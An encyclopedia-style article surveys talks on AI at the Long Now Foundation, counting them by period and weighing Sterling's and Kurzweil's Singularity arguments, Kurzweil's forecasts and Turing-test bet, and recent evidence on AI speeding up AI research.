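# Talks on artificial intelligence and the future of computing at the Long Now Foundation

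## The lecture series and how often it took up AI

The Long Now Foundation is a non-profit organisation in San Francisco that promotes long-term thinking. It has held public lectures since November 2003 in a series now called Long Now Talks, formerly Seminars About Long-term Thinking (SALT). A smaller series began in 2014 at The Interval, the foundation's bar. Most of the talks are about other subjects, such as cities, climate, extinct animals, clocks and old film of San Francisco. The few about artificial intelligence (AI) range from 2004, when the subject was still largely speculation, to late 2026, when AI was in everyday use.

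### The foundation and its founders

In the 1990s Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had designed parallel supercomputers, proposed a mechanical clock that would keep time for 10,000 years. Many of his friends worried at first that he was having a mid-life crisis, according to the introduction to Stewart Brand's *The Clock of the Long Now* (1998). They came to support the idea, and in 1996 a group of them led by Brand set up the foundation to build the clock. Because of its 10,000-year horizon, the foundation writes years with five digits, such as 02026 for 2026, which leaves room for dates after 9999.

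Brand had made his name with the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which he edited and published from 1968 to 1985, and in 1984 he founded The WELL, an early online community in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Gresham College's *Stewart Brand*. The musician Brian Eno, another cofounder, wrote the essay that gave the "long now" its name, and he delivered the first lecture. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, is a long-standing board member who has spoken in both series and often asks the questions after other speakers' talks. In mid-2026 the Long Now Foundation's *Board* page still listed Brand, Eno and Kelly as directors, but not Hillis. Hillis, Brand and Kelly had all spent much of their careers around computers and the people who build them, so the series always had contacts in AI.

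### How a talk runs and what record it leaves

A talk usually takes place on a weekday evening before a paying audience. For spring 2026, the Fort Mason Center arts complex listed 90-minute events starting at 7 p.m. in its Cowell Theater or at The Interval, a bar in the complex, with tickets from $25 to $100 before fees. The speaker lectures, often with slides, and then takes questions from a host on stage. Some evenings have no lecture. In 2019, for example, the novelist Ian McEwan read from his new book and talked with Brand, who worked from written questions from the audience.

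Brand both chose and questioned the speakers. In 2024 the podcast listing for the Long Now Foundation's *Seminars About Long-term Thinking* still described the series as "curated and hosted" by him. By the following year the executive director, Rebecca Lendl, was introducing the podcast, according to the transcript in Reboil's *What is Intelligence?* (2025). The number of AI talks therefore reflects the tastes of Brand and a few colleagues as well as the state of the technology.

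The foundation streams its talks live and later releases video and a podcast. Recordings of the main series from 2019 mostly run close to an hour and a half, and those from 2025 about an hour. For many of the earlier talks, the most convenient written source is a summary by Brand, which is weaker evidence than a recording. Brand chose what to keep when he condensed a long evening into a few paragraphs, and he was also the host and often an acquaintance or friend of the speaker. A recording preserves the speaker's hedges and shows which remarks were prepared and which answered a question. A summary tends to lose the hedges and that distinction, and its quotations are the speaker's words as Brand reported them.

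The official descriptions have a different weakness in that many were first written as advance publicity. On the older Interval page, the journalist Jacob Ward "will describe" the subject of his 2019 talk, and the podcast feed has the same paragraph in the past tense with almost no other changes. Such a text is good evidence of what the foundation advertised but not of what Ward said. The descriptions from 2025 read more like reports by someone who attended the talks.

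### The count

This section counts a talk as being about AI if its official title or description centres on AI, robots or the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The totals come from the foundation's listings. Its *Seminar List View* has 285 past entries up to October 2024. Twenty of these are for the Long Conversation of 2010, a relay of paired speakers, and counting it as one event reduces the total to 266. *The Conversations at The Interval* adds 120 talks, ten of which are also in the main list. The foundation's podcast feed adds two more from late 2024 and ten from 2025. For 2026, there are six talks from January to May and three events announced for the autumn.

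| Period | All talks | Centred on AI | Share | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2014 | 153 | 4 | 2.6% | 4 |
| 2015–2021 | 193 | 10 | 5.2% | 6 |
| 2022–2024 | 32 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2025 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 2026, to 10 November | 9 | 2 | 22% | 1 |

The four early talks were by the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling (June 2004), the inventor Ray Kurzweil (September 2005), the novelist Vernor Vinge (February 2007) and the thriller writer Daniel Suarez (August 2008). Kurzweil's title, "Kurzweil's Law", mentions neither AI nor the Singularity, but his talk is included because the law is his main argument that a Singularity is coming.

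The second period began in February 2015 at The Interval, where a co-founder of the firm that had designed the bar spoke about robots in architecture. The technology journalist John Markoff spoke that September about robots and people. The entrepreneur and novelist Rob Reid spoke in October 2017, and the Buddhist monk Tenzin Priyadarshi in January 2018. There were four events in 2019: the literary agent John Brockman's panel "Possible Minds" in February, and talks by McEwan in May, Ward in October and Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science, in November. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell spoke in August 2020 and the robot ethicist Kate Darling in August 2021.

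Of these ten talks, Reid's and Priyadarshi's are the least clearly about AI. The foundation advertised Reid's novel as touching on synthetic biology and terrorism as well as "super AI risk", and Priyadarshi's subject was the ethics of new technology in a time of "dawning AI". Without these two, the figure for 2015–2021 falls to eight, or 4.1%.

In 2025 the philosopher Benjamin Bratton spoke in January, the artist K Allado-McDowell in February, and Kim Carson, who had worked on AI in education at IBM, in April. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas followed in September, and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's material and political consequences, spoke late in the year. In April 2026 the historian of science Claire Isabel Webb and the mathematician Nina Miolane compared brains with artificial neural networks. The Long Now Foundation's *On Interdependence* (2026) announced a joint evening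 with Agüera y Arcas and the writer Baratunde Thurston for 22 October.

The borderline column holds talks about computing, algorithms or technology at large, in which AI is at most one strand:

- George Dyson, historian of computing, in 2004 and 2013
- Tim O'Reilly, technology publisher, in 2012 ("Birth of the Global Mind") and 2018
- Kevin Kelly, in 2014 and twice in 2016
- Mike Kuniavsky, a designer at the research laboratory PARC, on "algorithm farming", in 2016
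- Brian Christian, author of *Algorithms to Live By*, in 2016
- Samuel Arbesman, a complexity scientist, on systems too complicated to understand, in 2016
- Coco Krumme, on the overreach of optimisation, in 2023
- the multi-speaker event of 10 November 2026, Long Now Foundation's *Entangled Intelligences* (2026), whose stated subject is intelligence across species, "from the biological to the synthetic"

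This count excludes Kelly's two 2016 talks because neither title mentions AI, and neither does the foundation's description of the June event at The Interval. Readers are most likely to object to this exclusion, since he said a lot about AI that year. Others might also include Gurjeet Singh's 2019 talk on finding patterns in data, or Robert McIntyre's 2020 talk on preserving brains so that minds might one day be uploaded.

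### Did AI grow in prominence after 2015?

The number of talks on AI rose from four in the first period to ten in the second, but much of that increase came from the opening of The Interval, after which the foundation held more talks overall. It had held about a dozen a year before then, and held about thirty a year from 2015 to 2019, on subjects as varied as cocktails and Viking axes. AI's share of all talks rose from 2.6% to 5.2%, which is weak evidence of a shift toward AI because the counts are so small. If topics were distributed at random, a difference of that size would occur about one time in four.

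The frequency of AI talks changed even less in the main series alone, which had four among 140 events up to 2014 and four among 98 from 2015 to 2021. The early four all fell within the first 57 events, a rate of 7%. After Suarez's talk in August 2008, the series held 135 events without a title on AI before "Possible Minds" in February 2019, even though neural networks became the dominant approach in AI during that decade. The Interval partly filled the gap from 2015, and in the summer of 2016 the two series held five of the borderline talks within about fourteen weeks. Brand and his colleagues had noticed the change, but they mostly approached it through algorithms and technology in general.

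No talk centred on AI between Darling's in August 2021 and Bratton's in January 2025. This gap is odder than the other because OpenAI released ChatGPT during it, in November 2022. The 2023 and 2024 programme included talks on psychedelics, old trees, sharing, globalisation and Indigenous sovereignty. Krumme's September 2023 talk on optimisation came closest to AI.

The foundation held only 32 talks in those three years, at roughly a third of its yearly rate before the pandemic. If AI's share of talks had stayed at its 2015–2021 level, the expected number of AI talks would be fewer than two, with a nearly one-in-five chance of none. So the series did not obviously turn away from AI. It carried on much as before while public interest in AI grew rapidly, which is still surprising for a lecture series run by people from the computer industry.

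Seven of the 19 talks from 2025 and 2026 centre on AI, compared with 14 of the 378 before them. This tenfold rise in share is too large to put down to chance. It also looks planned, since by the middle of 2025 the Long Now Foundation was publishing essays on its website under the heading "Neural Media", including pieces by Carson and Allado-McDowell. Outside money may have contributed in 2026, when the John Templeton Foundation helped fund both of the year's AI talks. The evidence that AI grew more prominent after 2015 is therefore weak for the years up to 2021 and strong from 2025 onwards.

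Several things limit the count:

- For main-series talks before late 2018 it goes by title alone, so a speaker who gave half an hour to AI under some other heading does not appear. The astronomer Martin Rees, who spoke in 2010 and 2019, had already written a book that listed AI among the extreme threats to civilisation.
- Evenings of short talks by foundation members count as one event each, whatever the members talked about.
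- The podcast feed leaves out the members' evenings and the yearly archive-film shows, both of which are in the older totals. The true share for 2025 is probably a little under half.
- Local groups such as Long Now Boston run their own programmes, which are not in these figures.

### Who did not speak

Neither Nick Bostrom nor Eliezer Yudkowsky appears in the listings. Bostrom is the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea of an uncontrollable machine mind to a wide readership. Yudkowsky has argued since the early 2000s that such a machine would probably kill everyone. Both wrote about the far future of humanity, which is the foundation's subject, and Yudkowsky worked for years in the same metropolitan area as the foundation. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Toby Ord, who have all warned publicly about AI, are missing too. The listings don't show who declined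 an invitation, so these absences may be due to Brand's choice, their own, or scheduling.

Novelists gave five of the 14 AI talks before 2025 (Sterling, Vinge, Suarez, Reid and McEwan), more than researchers did. The closest the series came to the research field concerned with AI risk was "Possible Minds", on 25 February 2019, which the Long Now Foundation's *Possible Minds* (2019) page describes as a "Seminar on Artificial Intelligence". Brockman interviewed three contributors to his book of that name: Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and prominent voice on controlling advanced AI; Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and well-known sceptic of fears about advanced AI; and Alison Gopnik, a psychologist. Kelly ran the questions afterwards. The podcast feed omits this talk but includes the ones before and after it.

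## The Singularity: Bruce Sterling against Ray Kurzweil

Planning for centuries makes sense only if people can know something about the centuries ahead. In *The Singularity*, a chapter of *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand wrote that by the late 1990s many technologists, including Hillis, doubted that anyone could see past the coming Singularity. The word comes from physics, where it means the centre of a black hole, where the known laws break down. Vernor Vinge applied it to history in stories he wrote in the mid-1980s. His characters, temporarily sealed out of time, return to find that humanity has vanished after a period in which inventions that used to take years took months and then days. Some enthusiasts expected the Singularity in about 2035.

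Brand worried that the expectation of the Singularity was already changing how people behaved, whether or not it ever happened. They treated the world a few decades away as unknowable, so haste began to look like a virtue. He also feared a split between people close to the leading edge of technology, who would understand the world, and everyone else. He assumed that humanity would somehow avoid the Singularity, partly by warning about it early. Within two years of starting its lectures, the foundation had hosted talks by both a critic of the idea and its best-known advocate.

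### Sterling's objections

Sterling (2004), in *The Singularity*, treated the idea as both a real threat and a fantasy that deserved mockery. Believers argue that a machine more intelligent than people will design a still more intelligent one, which will design the next, faster each time. Sterling's main objection, a logical one, was that nobody had defined "intelligence", and that without a definition "it is very easy to divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. The believers' argument works only if intelligence is a single quantity that can rise without limit. Without a unit for measuring it, nobody can say whether the tenth step would be larger or smaller than the first.

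Sterling also said the Singularity reminded him of the dot-com bubble of the 1990s because "it has no business model". He argued that progress was uneven, since computer networks had sped up wildly but water networks had not, and the world was running short of water. His jibe that 2005 had nearly arrived and the world was still intelligible was weaker. Vinge had said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so the period he predicted had not yet begun.

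Sterling then found three earlier events of the same kind. The atomic bomb changed the world suddenly, then became another tool and another problem. LSD felt world-changing to the people who took it, but it had mostly disappeared. Computer viruses multiplied exponentially, but the internet kept working. These examples show that people can mistake a shock for the end of history. They are weaker evidence against Vinge, because his prediction depends on a technology being able to design a better version of itself, and none of these could.

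He sorted people's reactions to the Singularity into five:

- Most people don't know about it and don't care.
- Transhumanists look forward to becoming superhuman.
- Passive believers wait for it to happen to them, in what he called "the Rapture of the Nerds".
- Frightened people expect an apocalypse. He thought this group was shrinking, because it tires of any one apocalypse.
- A resistance wants to give up selected technologies. Its best-known member was the computer scientist Bill Joy.

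Sterling turned out to sympathise with the resistance. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. He described three ways in which a society might slow a runaway technology:

- Scientists could change what they honour, and give their highest prestige to responsible restraint, with a "Relinquishment Nobel", instead of to the most dangerous new science.
- Commerce could destroy the prestige of science by turning scientists into mercenaries and keepers of company secrets. Sterling thought this would still be dangerous.
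- After a new technology had levelled a few cities, a frightened world could accept a global government that watched and punished suspect technologists.

None of these is attractive, and only the first is something a society might choose calmly. Sterling also guessed that if a Singularity came, people would find most of life after it banal, and that there would be several Singularities, all messy and on different schedules.

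### Kurzweil's law and its arithmetic

Fifteen months later, Kurzweil (2005) argued the opposite case to an audience of 650 in *Kurzweil's Law*. He said that people misjudge the future because they expect it to move at the pace of the recent past. His law of accelerating returns holds that technology and evolution progress exponentially, but a short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. Sceptics of the Human Genome Project, for instance, thought in year 10 of its 15 that they were being proved right, but the project finished on time.

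As evidence, he showed a rapid series of graphs covering transistors, clock speed, memory prices, bandwidth, supercomputers, internet traffic, the cost of reading DNA and the shrinking size of mechanical devices. All showed exponential growth, and he said that everything in information technology was doubling every 12 to 15 months. When one method reaches its limits, he argued, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He made the same argument in more detail in his statement for *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), where he counted five successive methods of computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and expected three-dimensional chips to be the sixth. He thought overall progress was predictable even though single projects were not, and the dot-com crash did not show on his curve of American online sales.

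The most striking claim in the talk was numerical. Kurzweil said that the rate of progress doubles about every ten years, so that the next 90 years would bring changes equal to those of the last 10,000 years, and the next 100 years changes equal to the last 20,000. The sum is easy to check. Take a year of progress at today's rate as the unit. If each decade brings twice as much as the one before, the coming decade brings 20 units, the next 40, and so on:

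- nine decades: 20 + 40 + … + 5,120 = 10 × (2¹⁰ − 2) = 10,220
- ten decades: 20 + 40 + … + 10,240 = 10 × (2¹¹ − 2) = 20,460

These match his figures, but the result depends entirely on the assumed doubling. If the rate doubled every 20 years instead, a century would bring about 1,060 units, and at a constant rate it would bring 100. His graphs measure transistors, prices and patents, not "progress" as such. To draw conclusions about progress in general, he had to assume that the whole advances as fast as its fastest parts. Sterling's complaint about "intelligence" applies equally to "progress".

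The comparison also contains an error, which may be Kurzweil's or Brand's. The sum gives 10,000 years of change *at today's rate*, far more than the last 10,000 years brought, because by Kurzweil's own law change was much slower for most of that time. If the doubling ran backwards without limit, all of past history would add up to only 20 years of change at today's rate, and the decade after the talk would have equalled it. Kurzweil could answer that the growth rate was lower in the past, which makes the historical total larger, but still well short of 10,000.

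Kurzweil expected a gradual transition to superhuman machine intelligence, a "soft takeoff", which made him a conservative among believers. When the audience asked about limited resources, he said that nanotechnology would remove the limits. He hesitated only when Brand asked, through Kelly, whether anything would or should remain slow as everything else sped up, a question central to the foundation. After a long pause Kurzweil answered that "even meditation will go quicker", and after another pause added that it might seem slow. In February 2007 Vinge gave a talk in the series, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?", in which he outlined futures without one.

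### Kurzweil's forecasts against the record

Kurzweil gave dates, which makes him easier to check than Sterling. The forecasts for 2010 mostly failed.

| Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers disappear into clothing, bodies and buildings | 2010 | Missed; people still carry visible phones and laptops |
| Every linked device is also a server, in a "World Wide Mesh" | 2010 | Missed; computing moved into large data centres |
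| Devices project images onto the retina | 2010 | Missed as an everyday technology |
| Search engines offer information unasked | 2010 | Phone assistants began to do this about two years late |
| Nanobots occupy and enhance the nervous system | 2030 | No sign of it |
| Scientists have reverse-engineered the brain | 2030 | Not close |
| $1,000 of computing equals a thousand human brains | 2030 | Far behind |

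The last forecast concerns computing, Kurzweil's strongest subject. In his statement for the bet, he put the brain's capacity at about 20 million billion operations a second and said that ordinary silicon would reach it before 2020. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 passed that speed in 2013. His target for 2030 is a thousand brains' worth of computing for $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, launched in 2025 at $1,999, has a rated peak of roughly 3.4 million billion operations a second, at very low precision. At that price, $1,000 bought about a twelfth of one brain by his estimate. Five more annual doublings would still leave it short of the target by a factor of several hundred.

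Computing has kept getting cheaper, but more slowly than Kurzweil said it would. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI found in 2022 that the computing power per dollar of graphics chips had doubled about every two and a half years. Over 20 years that multiplies it by 256, while a doubling every 15 months would multiply it by about 65,000. Clock speed, one of the curves he showed, had nearly stopped rising by the time he spoke. Chipmakers turned to running many processors side by side, which fits his claim that new methods replace exhausted ones, but the switch did not maintain the old pace of improvement.

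Sterling's remark about business models was about the Singularity, which nobody sells. Applied to AI, it has aged badly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised about $81 billion in November 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest share offering ever. Selling shares is not making a profit, and the dot-com companies sold shares too. But firms and individuals now pay for AI on a large scale, and nobody in 2004 could point to a product like it.

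### Whether AI is speeding itself up

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a speech at an International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok that the Singularity has already begun (*Import AI 477*, Clark 2026). He quoted Vinge and pointed to new AI results in mathematics, biology and laboratory work. He has an obvious stake in the claim, but outside measurements give it some support.

The best-known of these comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" measure does not use the word "intelligence". As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that horizons were doubling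 about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kurzweil gave a much slower doubling time of 12 to 15 months for information technology, although he was counting hardware and prices.

How much the curve proves is in dispute:

- The doubling time itself looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain.
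- Equal multiples are not equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the jump from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours.
- Real work is messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's.
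- Judgment lags behind coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Sterling's guess about several Singularities on different schedules fits this pattern fairly well. Software is advancing quickly, while work that nobody can score automatically is moving more slowly.

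Besides capable models, however, Vinge's argument requires AI to shorten the time it takes to build better AI, and the evidence from the companies on this point conflicts. In October 2026 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. Parts of the work were becoming automatic, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Some weeks later, after the company had released four models in about five weeks, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal (2026) noted in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did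 not claim the process runs by itself.

The two statements may be compatible. Google's internal measure of capability had been rising steadily, and AI's help could explain much of why it kept rising as the problems got harder. That would be close to Kurzweil's picture of one source of growth replacing another. Or the executive may simply have described AI's contribution more generously in a newspaper interview than his staff did in a safety report.

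The signs of acceleration are stronger at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's scores on a benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI probably caused much of the change (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's estimate for progress in general was also about double, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher earlier, to 2027, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The one who expected the fastest AI progress had previously given even odds of it arriving before 2029.

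Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Sterling had imagined commerce turning scientists into "top-secret mandarins". Some of that secrecy now exists, but it hasn't slowed AI development so far.

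A doubling of pace over a year or so is at most a soft takeoff. On that narrow point, the record favours Kurzweil over those who believe in a sudden leap, but it doesn't yet show whether the pace will keep rising.

### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil had also put money on his view. Long Bets, a project of the foundation, keeps a public record of wagers on the future and gives the stakes to charity, as Wired explained in 2002. In its first bet, Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, judges exchange typed messages with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if he loses.

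Kurzweil (2002) set out the conditions in *A wager on the Turing test*, and they are much harder than a casual chat. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and must do at least as well as two of the three humans when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

Kapor's central argument was that a machine could not pass as human even after reading a whole library, because people get most of their knowledge from having a body and living among other people, and never put it into words. Kurzweil expected engineers to copy the brain's methods first and then let the machine read everything. Developers instead trained language models on enormous amounts of text without first working out how the brain learns. Kurzweil was wrong about the method, but the fluency of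 these models is a serious problem for Kapor's argument.

The bet was still open in April 2026, when its Long Bets page showed no result. When the developers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman claimed in 2014 that it had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil himself rejected the claim and predicted a long run of dubious ones, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Rapaport (2026) points out that people still dispute whether today's language models have passed any proper version of the test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where Barnett (2020) posed the question in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, users have put Kurzweil's chances at 85%. Anyone who calls an official session before the last one, in 2029, has to pay for it.

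## Intelligence as a network of people and machines

Kapor and Kurzweil's bet treats machine intelligence as a single machine that judges can compare with a single person. Many speakers in the series thought of it differently, as something that grows out of a network in which people are already parts. Supporters of this view, the one most at home at Long Now, tend to run three claims together:

- AIs will be many, and unlike people.
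- People and machines already form one larger intelligence.
- This is good news.

None of these three claims follows from the others. Many strange AIs might never form one mind, and a mind made of people and machines might be bad for the people in it. Kevin Kelly has made all three, at greater length than anyone else in the series.

### Kelly's technium

In *Technium Unbound*, Kelly (2014) tried to treat more scientifically the old poetic idea that all the technology on Earth behaves like one organism. He began with a computer mouse. The audience could not have made one even by working together, because a mouse depends on hundreds of other technologies and each of those depends on hundreds more. The artist Thomas Thwaites once tried to build a toaster from raw ore and oil. By Kelly's account, it cost $2,000, compared with about $30 in a shop, and worked for 30 seconds. Kelly calls the whole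 web of interdependent technologies the "technium".

Kelly compared this web to a beehive, which controls its temperature and keeps memories for years, although a single bee lives for six weeks and can't control its own temperature. He called such a thing a superorganism and gave four signs: it regulates itself, it follows regular scaling laws, it never comes to rest, and it does things that none of its parts do. His example of the last was a stock-market "flash crash" that he said nobody had explained. If he meant the crash of May 2010, he was wrong, since American regulators published an explanation that year, tracing it to one large automated sale and the reactions of other traders' programs. The crash is still a fair example of a result that nobody intended.

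Kelly called the technium a planet-sized "technological mushroom", perhaps with a little autonomy, but he didn't claim that it was clever. He proposed the name "holos" for the technium, humanity and the living Earth together.

The numbers were the weakest part of the talk. The advance publicity listed 4 billion mobile phones, 80 quintillion transistor chips, a million miles of fibre-optic cable and 6 billion human minds, but in the talk Kelly showed one quintillion transistors, 55 trillion links, 100 billion clicks a day and 1,000 communication satellites. He told the audience that such figures "don't really mean anything", and another talk in the series supports him. The historian George Dyson had said the year before that the world was adding five or six trillion transistors a second (Dyson (2013)). At that rate, factories would make Kelly's quintillion in about two days.

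Kelly relied more on a comparison with the brain. He said that the web had roughly as many links as a brain has neurons and synapses, that it doubled every 18 months, and that by 2040 the machine would exceed all the humans on Earth. These figures are inconsistent. The 26 years from 2014 to 2040 allow about 17 doublings, which would take the web from the equivalent of one brain to roughly 165,000. Matching 7 billion brains would require 33 doublings, which would take until about 2063. A link between two web pages also does far less than a synapse, so even the starting point is doubtful.

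He also said that the technium consumes three quarters of the energy people use, for example when they heat a garage for the car. But people heat the garage because they want the car, and the energy used in almost any human activity could be counted as serving either people or technology.

Brand asked Kelly what evidence would show that no superorganism existed. Kelly admitted he had no good answer, but suggested that a network that never did anything unexpected would count against him. Any large system surprises its engineers, so hardly any network could provide this evidence. He also predicted that within ten years a million people would suddenly gather in one place. More than a million marched in Santiago, Chile, in October 2019, but crowds that large gathered before the internet existed, and Kelly doubted that one would convince anybody. "Technium" is a useful name for the way technologies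 depend on one another, but calling them an organism is still a metaphor.

### AI as electricity

Kelly returned twice in the summer of 2016, after publishing a book on 12 trends that he thought would shape the next 30 years. In *The Inevitable*, an evening at The Interval on 7 June, Kelly (2016) discussed virtual reality and the on-demand economy with the audience. On 14 July he gave a fuller talk, "The Next 30 Digital Years", in the main series. According to Brand's summary, Kelly (2016) expected makers to add "artificial smartnesses" to everything, each different from human intelligence and from the others. People would use them as they use electricity, and humans and AIs would depend on each other as "cyber-centaurs". Everyone would have to keep upgrading to avoid falling behind.

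When asked what worried him, he said cyberwar. There were no rules on whether a country was allowed to disable an enemy's banking system, and he thought it might take disasters before anyone wrote any. He had raised the same worry in 2014, adding that the internet had no backup.

The writer Dylan Tweney was in the audience in July and published a review the next day. Tweney, in *A future we may not want*, admired Kelly's earlier work but found this talk superficial, and the future it described disturbing. He made three main complaints:

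- Kelly repeated the claim that ownership was becoming less important, because Uber owns no taxis and Airbnb no hotels. Tweney replied that these companies own what matters, the marketplaces, and that smaller rivals can't compete with them.
- A 30-year forecast left out climate change, the loss of species, the concentration of wealth and the political anger that came with it.
- Kelly gave people almost no way to choose this future or refuse it, or even to judge whether it was good.

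The last complaint is a little unfair to Kelly's work as a whole. In 2014 he said that people should engage with technology by using it, then correct it as they would a child, and that many choices remained open even where the general direction was fixed. But Tweney's point about ownership damages the whole picture of a shared network, because millions of people can be part of a system that a few companies own. Tweney thought Kelly and Brand "hopelessly clueless" when they went on to discuss whether capitalism was giving way to a sharing economy.

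### One general model or many kinds of mind?

Kelly (2015) had made his fullest case for variety in *Call Them Artificial Aliens*, an essay for Edge, John Brockman's website. He argued that human intelligence looks general only because people have met so few other minds: "It is only one species of thinking." The most useful machines would therefore think what people can't. He expected problems such as quantum gravity to need other intelligences, and thought some later problems might need hundreds of species of mind. In the July 2016 talk he called for people to invent "as many kinds of intelligence as possible".

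Developers have so far mostly relied on a single model or many similar agents rather than Kelly's hundreds of species. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by one unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic used dozens of agents, more like near-copies than different species, to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, as its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes.

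His own comparison with electricity might have led him to expect a few big general systems rather than a great variety of small ones, because electricity is the same in every socket and comes from a few large generators. In 2014 he had also noted that an AI service gets smarter as more people use it, and then attracts more users. That feedback also favours a few big systems.

Kelly was right, however, that machines would not think like people. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A person who could prove new theorems would rarely have those weaknesses. The two leading models also differed from each other. OpenAI's scored 17 points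 lower than Anthropic's on the real work, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index.

The idea of centaurs, teams of people and AIs, has a mixed record. At Google, people and AIs work in partnership, and most code changes still need some human help. But a model that makes progress on a research problem from a single prompt needs much less human help.

### Is the network already intelligent?

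Other speakers emphasized the people in the network more than new kinds of AI. According to Brand's summary, the publisher Tim O'Reilly said in a 2012 talk that the global mind was not an AI but "us, connected and augmented." He pointed to Wikipedia, to smartphones as an "outboard brain" and to Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and was being adapted to advise doctors. He thought generosity sustained the global mind, because people online gained status by what they gave away. Companies have since trained commercial models on much of what those people shared.

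George Dyson had held a similar view from the start of the series. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2004), he described computing as still parasitic on people, who were becoming part of a great collective organism. In a later Edge talk, *AI That Evolves in the Wild*, he argued that people were now building analogue computers on a very large scale without anyone organising it.

Danny Hillis spoke at Long Now on the Clock in 2004 and, with Brian Eno, on the foundation in 2014, though he might have been the obvious person to lecture on this subject. At Kelly's talk in 2014, Brand recalled Hillis saying that he would study synthetic biology, not computer science, if he were a graduate student now.

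In *Emergences*, a talk at an Edge meeting outside the Long Now series, Hillis (2019) argued that corporations and nation states are the first superhuman intelligences. Chemicals organised themselves into cells, cells into bodies, and people into societies. At each step, he said, a separate system for handling information appeared, such as DNA, nerves or writing. Corporations are hybrids of people and machines, and computers let them hold together at sizes that used to make them fall apart. Employees could once ignore a policy that was unkind or made no sense, but they often can't when it is built into the software.

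Hillis's account is more precise than Kelly's because it names the larger minds and describes how they work. It is also much less cheerful. Hillis said that corporations develop goals that differ from those of their founders, shareholders, workers or customers, and that AI mostly serves as the brains of these hybrids. He thought no individual could control them, citing the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's law that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. The law limits control less than he suggested, because only complete control of a company would require that many states. A tax, a ban or a break-up order requires far fewer. Hillis himself wanted people to work out rules for corporations before worrying about imaginary robots.

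### Bratton and the thinking planet

In 2025 two speakers described the network as much older and larger. In *A Philosophy of Planetary Computation*, Bratton (2025) said that people had discovered computation as much as invented it, and that the planet computes through them. He asked the audience to imagine a fast-forwarded film of the Earth's whole history, in which the planet grows a shell of satellites, cables and sensors in the last instant.

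Bratton's clearest example was climate change. No person can perceive a change in the global climate. Scientists know of it through satellites, ocean sensors, ice cores and supercomputer models, so in his view the concept of climate change is a product of planetary computation. He called such technologies "existential", a term he took from the novelist Stanisław Lem, because they change how people understand the world. The telescope did this when it helped to show that the Earth goes round the Sun. Bratton expected AI to change how people understand thinking.

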